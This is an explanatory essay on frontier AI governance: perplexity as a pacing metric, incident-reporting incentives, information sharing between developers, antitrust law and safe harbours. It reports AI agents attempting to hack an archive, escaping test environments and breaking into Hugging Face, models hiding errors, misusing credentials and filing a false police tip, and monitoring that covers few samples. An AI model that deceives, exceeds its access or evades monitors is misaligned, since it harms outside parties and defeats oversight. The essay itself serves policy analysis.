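In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity avoids most of these complications because it needs no harness, tools or repeated attempts. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code.

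A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss. Perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better.

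In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge body of data. If so, progress in prediction should reveal the trend behind many separate abilities. He wants developers to compare their models' perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. They could agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

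Pachocki supported the proposal with OpenAI's own figures, even though they help competitors gauge the company's progress. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

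These data can show changes in the pace of AI progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The data also included an internal model, which they left out of the fit. A regulator with such figures could notice an acceleration before the resulting products go on sale.

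Perplexity also has an advantage over training compute because it captures improvements from better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who made this point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the proposal to the White House Accords, under which, he said, AI developers had agreed to establish safety standards.

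### Anthropic's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the data and published the company's own loss curve. He regards loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss misses what models learn in reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score combines many tests, and higher is better:

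| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

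Kaplan's second objection is that a company could game the measure at almost no cost, by adjusting training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot this. A change in the training objective or in how the model divides text into tokens would be harder to judge, because the company might have a legitimate reason for it.

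Third, limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to make models act against human intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies to check the figures.

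### How far apart the two sides are

Kaplan's first objection is convincing, but Pachocki had already accepted much of it. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among four weaknesses of his own proposal. The others were the difficulty of comparing companies, the weak link to tests that could guide action, and uncertainty about how low perplexity can go. He also proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's criticism applies most strongly to a limit on loss alone.

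Comparing results between companies is a bigger practical problem for a regulator. Two models that both give a passage a total probability of 1 in 256 predict it equally well, but if one divides the passage into eight tokens and the other into four, their perplexities are 2 and 4. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token would solve this particular problem.

OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase, and Anthropic used its own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset. It would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict its text too well.

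Anthropic's capability score has a similar weakness. It comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the research group, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public index. This means outsiders can't reproduce the scores in Kaplan's argument.

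Perplexity would be more useful as one field in a regular report than as a limit. Thezvi argues that the change from one model to the next within a company is informative even if the figures can't yet be compared across companies. A company also has less reason to manipulate a figure that doesn't determine whether it may train its next model. Larsen and colleagues go further and support a limit despite its flaws, if a reasonable third party administers it, because they expect the standard to improve.

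### What a common format could leave out

Standardised forms can favour facts that are easy to report. The Model Documentation Form, the most standardised document in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has tick-boxes for whether a model handles text, images, audio or video. Providers also enter the number of parameters, to at least two significant figures, and describe the model's architecture in a recommended 20 words. The form has no field for safety test results, which go into the free-form Model Report, and the AI Office sees the form only on request.

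The amount of computing used to train a model is also easy to report, but California's threshold of 10^26 operations may already leave out some very capable models. Anthropic disclosed that it used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

A format that names particular tests will also become outdated. Understanding AI shows MMLU scores rising from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting them. If a regulator had required MMLU scores in 2023, developers would still be reporting them, even though they would barely distinguish frontier models.

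Some of the most important information has no settled test yet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing resources. A reporting format limited to test scores would omit all three. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company.

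The EU's Model Report is currently meant to contain most of what a regulator needs, including the developer's reasoning, but comparing two reports takes skilled staff and a lot of reading. A common format for reporting the conditions of each test would make comparison easier without restricting which tests developers run or changing the written justification. The risk of leaving out important information would be much greater if regulators replaced the report with a few scores, or required developers to stay within a limit on a single score.

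## Why competing developers report or withhold

A law can require incident reports and test results, but a self-interested company will comply only if withholding them is likely to hurt it more than reporting them.

### The reporting inequality

A self-interested developer reports an incident if

C − B < p × L,

where C is the cost of reporting, B is any benefit from it, p is the chance that someone discovers an unreported incident, and L is the loss that would follow. The cost can include lawsuits, bad publicity, a delayed product and help to rivals, who might learn how a model works or where it is weak.

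California, New York and Illinois can all fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected fine is at most $200,000. The fine alone makes reporting worthwhile only if the net cost of reporting, C − B, is below that amount. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's fines, takes in $200,000 in about three and a half hours.

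Suppose the net cost of reporting is $5 million. The table shows how much the company must stand to lose before reporting pays. All the numbers except the fine are illustrative.

| Chance of discovery | Total loss needed | Loss needed on top of the $1 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million | $99 million |
| 20% | $25 million | $24 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $9 million |
| 80% | $6.25 million | $5.25 million |

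If the chance of discovery is 20%, the other $24 million would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits or an order to withdraw the model. Such losses can be large. Cruise's suspended permits probably hurt it far more than its fines did. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover also changes the result. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that fine would be €300 million, or an expected €60 million at a 20% chance of discovery.

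Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, derive a similar condition for companies that suffer cyberattacks. In their model, a company that conceals a breach and is caught pays both the sanction, S, and the disclosure cost it was trying to avoid, q. It reports only if the probability of an audit is at least

q / (q + S).

If disclosing a breach costs a company $5 million and the fine for hiding it is $1 million, regulators would have to audit 83% of companies for reporting to cost no more than hiding. If they audited only 20%, the fine would have to be $20 million. Laube and Böhme assume that an audit finds every breach, which is optimistic, so real audits would have to be more frequent or fines higher.

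Disclosure costs may be much greater than $5 million. Laube and Böhme cite an estimate that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be $2.1 billion. The estimate is more than a decade old. It also concerns public announcements, so a confidential report should cost much less unless it leaks.

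### Evidence of unreported AI incidents

Whether an incident is discovered depends heavily on whether it affects anyone outside the company. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI research organisation GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and the developers' own announcements.

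Discovery by outsiders can be slow and uncertain. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes apparent attempts by AI agents to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September, almost 16 weeks after the second one. It noted similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

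Some companies do disclose incidents that outsiders would probably have missed. Anthropic revealed that one of its models had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site had marked the tip as spam, and nobody had forwarded it. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) describes six cases that OpenAI disclosed from training and evaluation, including some in which models hid errors and misused credentials. Staff may feel a duty to disclose such cases, or the company may gain from appearing open, a gain that would count as part of B.

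These disclosures don't show how many incidents companies missed or withheld. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI misbehaviour, notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. If monitors checked a random 20% of a model's activity and recognised every incident they saw, they would still find only one in five.

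Users' reports can't make up for what developers withhold. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that looked for deceptive AI behaviour in posts on X, concludes that users probably under-report it substantially. Many don't recognise the behaviour or don't bother to post about it, and professional software developers may be unable to share transcripts for confidentiality reasons. Nobody can determine the true rate without AI companies' internal monitoring data.

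A company can also avoid a duty to report by not looking for incidents. In Laube and Böhme's model, auditors can't tell a company that concealed a breach from one that never noticed it, so they punish both, which gives companies a reason to search. But a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), predicts that companies under such a duty will spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

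### Reciprocity with three firms

Companies that share information with each other, instead of reporting it to an authority, can get something in return. Suppose three developers each know of a different weakness that also affects the other two. Sharing its information costs a firm 2 and gives each of the other two a benefit of 1.5. If all three share, each gains 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1. What happens when one stops depends on who has access:

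| | Open access | Access only for firms that share |
|---|---|---|
| All three share | Each gains 1 | Each gains 1 |
| One stops sharing | It gains 3, and the other two lose 0.5 each | It gains 0, and the other two lose 0.5 each |
| Nobody shares | Each gains 0 | Each gains 0 |

With open access, a firm does better by taking the others' information and withholding its own. If all three reason this way, nobody shares and each misses the gain of 1. Excluding firms that don't share removes the incentive to withhold, because withholding then cuts a firm's gain from 1 to 0. Data for Road Safety, the car makers' hazard scheme, has a similar rule.

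Exclusion does not guarantee sharing. If one firm leaves, the remaining two lose 0.5 each and would do better to stop as well. A firm that expects the others not to share has no reason to start. Repeated exchanges help, because a firm that gains 3 once and then nothing falls behind a member that keeps sharing after the third round. But exclusion works only if members can judge what the others contribute, and a developer could share trivial weaknesses while withholding a serious one.

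### Research on sharing between rivals

Economists have studied these incentives mainly in cybersecurity, where the US government has encouraged companies to pool information about attacks since the late 1990s. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) summarises earlier work by Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, who found that sharing can improve security but also tempts companies to rely on each other's spending and invest too little themselves.

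Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more optimistic result. In their model, two competitors choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. Sharing makes both products more attractive and softens price competition. When one firm shares or invests more, the other has a reason to do the same, and the benefits are greater when the products are close substitutes. That is encouraging for AI, because many customers can easily switch between companies' models. But without an additional incentive, the firms still share less than would be best for society.

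The result depends on customers rewarding better security and on information not leaking. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a software company cut ties with CERT, which collects reports of security flaws, after accusing it of passing on details that reached potential competitors.

In a less encouraging model cited by Laube and Böhme, Liu and colleagues found that companies willingly share security information when the information assets they protect complement each other, but don't share it when the assets are substitutes. The weights of two comparable frontier models are arguably substitutes, since a spy may need only one of them. A developer that helped a rival improve its defences could become the easier target.

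All these models concern attacks from outside. In many AI incidents, a developer's own model misbehaved, so a report reveals more about the product than a report of an outside attack would, and sharing it probably harms the developer more. The few observations of actual practice support this. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of how organisations handle reports of flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers share these reports with competitors, even where several models might have the same flaw. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists legal risk and the fear of helping competitors among the reasons companies withhold information about cyberattacks. In 2019, the European Commission found similar concerns about lack of trust and unclear benefits among holders of transport data.

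### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main sharing scheme among frontier developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as covering three kinds of information:

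- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously

Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including evaluating models, improving safeguards and planning incident responses. The car makers similarly restrict the use of shared data.

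The evidence that members use the agreement is vague. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information on safety protocols, and the Forum has used the agreement to develop resources against cyber and biological risks. The update doesn't give the number of exchanges or identify any flaw that a member fixed as a result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether it excludes members that contribute nothing.

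The most specific example of competing developers sharing information is second-hand. A web article, *Frontier Model Forum*, refers to an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing methods of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the outputs. Such copying harms all three companies, and they can warn each other about it without admitting failures of their own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better for risks like this, which developers have a common interest in preventing.

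An escape from a test environment is more embarrassing to share. The agreement could cover it under autonomous capabilities, but it is not publicly known whether members warned each other of such escapes before July 2026. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after the break-in at Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The agreement was then 16 months old. Members had either not found these incidents or kept them from the public, and possibly from each other.

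An industry group linked to Nvidia plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). New schemes like these could bring in more companies, but they could also divide the contributions, and in the three-firm example a pool with only two members isn't worth joining.

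### What a regulator could give back

A confidential report to a regulator normally brings the developer little benefit. The regulator could publish general lessons, but a developer that reported nothing would benefit just as much. Laube and Böhme assume in their model that a company's report reduces the other company's risk, not its own. The regulator could send its lessons only to companies that report, but this would leave others exposed to known dangers and penalise a company that had no incidents to report.

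Benefits that only the reporting company receives should work better. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a paper on India, suggests legal protection for good-faith reports, favourable treatment in compliance checks and access to anonymised findings from the whole industry. A regulator with enough expertise could also help a developer find the cause of an incident or contact the people affected.

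*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, a bond with $24 million not yet returned would raise the loss to the $25 million needed to deter withholding. It is difficult to persuade companies to pay such a sum voluntarily.

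General lessons are a weak incentive to report, but they are still useful. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for incident reporting so that lessons would not stay within one company or country, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, recommends that a government database give the industry trend analyses and advice on good practice, and that reporting be as easy as possible.

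### Reasons for optimism and doubt

AI reporting has some advantages over the transport scheme because a few developers hold most of the information about frontier models, whereas timetable data is spread across hundreds of bus companies and other operators. A regulator can know the staff at each developer and notice when a developer stops reporting. This advantage is smaller for models that people can download and run on their own computers, because the original developer may never see what happens there. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

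Each report also has a designated recipient, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that being able to receive reports is not the same as being able to act on them. It advises governments to develop both abilities together. If officials lack the expertise to question a vague report, developers will soon learn that vague reports are enough.

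Some developers are asking for rules. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company would support bipartisan federal proposals on catastrophic risk, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A plausible commercial reason is that a duty on every developer removes the disadvantage of being the only one to disclose. But a company can support reporting in general while seeking a definition that covers few of its own incidents, and OpenAI's proposal for California was narrow.

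Unclear definitions are a serious obstacle to reporting because they let a company withhold a report without clearly breaking the law. The Forum wants precise thresholds for mandatory reports and thinks voluntary sharing is usually better for near misses, since too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. GovAI, by contrast, wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

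The events of 2026 support GovAI's position, because voluntary sharing had been in place for more than a year and gave neither the public nor, as far as is known, the authorities early warning of the escapes. The Forum's concern about volume is reasonable, but a short form for near misses would reduce it. The Forum also makes a good point that if a warning to a rival can trigger a legal duty to report, a company's lawyers may advise against sending it.

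Reporting seems most likely to work for incidents that harm another organisation, because that organisation may disclose them anyway. It is least likely to work for a company's internal failures when reporting them would reveal trade secrets or could support a lawsuit. Experience in other countries and industries suggests partial solutions.

### Competition law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and developers' lawyers may worry that sharing safety information could count as such an agreement. In testimony to Congress, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

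The antitrust risk seems manageable for narrow exchanges. Lehane said OpenAI needed no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Miller, a lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests. Telling a rival about a jailbreak doesn't limit what either company sells, but an agreement to slow the release of new models would. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) about that kind of agreement.

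A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow antitrust exemption for information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured such an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption will become law.

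AI companies have also sought a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed this as an attempt to keep out new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions. Seeking the broad and narrow exemptions together could delay the narrow one, which is easier to justify.

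Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle when a company reports to a regulator than when it shares information directly with rivals, because reporting involves no agreement between competitors. The regulator can then pass on the lesson without the companies talking to each other.

### Protection from liability

A frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how companies involve lawyers after a cyberattack and hide what their investigations find, to avoid creating proof of negligence. AI developers could easily do the same.

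A safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences of reporting, would reduce this cost. If legal risk accounted for $4 million of the $5 million in the earlier example, full protection would cut the net cost to $1 million. At a 20% chance of discovery, the loss from being discovered that would make reporting worthwhile would fall from $25 million to $5 million. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours in a pilot.

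A safe harbour that is too broad could prevent victims from getting compensation. A narrower version would stop courts from using the report itself as evidence but let victims prove the facts from other sources. It should also exclude false reports such as Cruise's, since a company could otherwise mislead the regulator and keep its protection.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, points to an EU regulation that requires reports on aviation safety, removes identifying details from them and avoids punishing honest mistakes. Reports can also go to a body that has no power to punish, as when US pilots report safety problems to NASA. Wei and Heim compare regulatory and non-regulatory recipients in their study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries.

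Reports are harder to anonymise in AI than in aviation. An airline's report can be hard to pick out among thousands of others, but there are only a few frontier developers, so readers may recognise a company from the type of model or the date. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes the resulting trade-off, in which categories must be detailed enough to distinguish incidents, but rare combinations of details can reveal who reported them.

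### Audits and whistleblowers

Safe harbours reduce the legal risk of reporting an incident, while audits and whistleblowers make a withheld incident more likely to be discovered. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may not check individual incident reports. An auditor who examined a random sample of monitoring alerts could find incidents that never reached the regulator, but only if the developer had kept the records. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Records of who opened an alert would also help an auditor tell whether the developer concealed an incident or didn't know about it.

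Employees can reveal incidents between audits. Suppose each employee who knows of a concealed incident has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With five such employees, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 5%. With 100, it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. The calculation is probably too optimistic, because colleagues face the same pressures and each may expect someone else to act. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, yet California's regulator said it learned of it from another agency.

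Legal protection and a confidential channel to the regulator could raise that 1%, but California's AI law protects only staff who work on critical safety risks, and New York's has no whistleblower provisions. Extending protection to every employee and contractor would matter most for incidents inside a company, where there may be no outside witness. An employee may also be able to show that managers knew about an incident and decided not to report it, which an auditor often can't establish from technical records alone.
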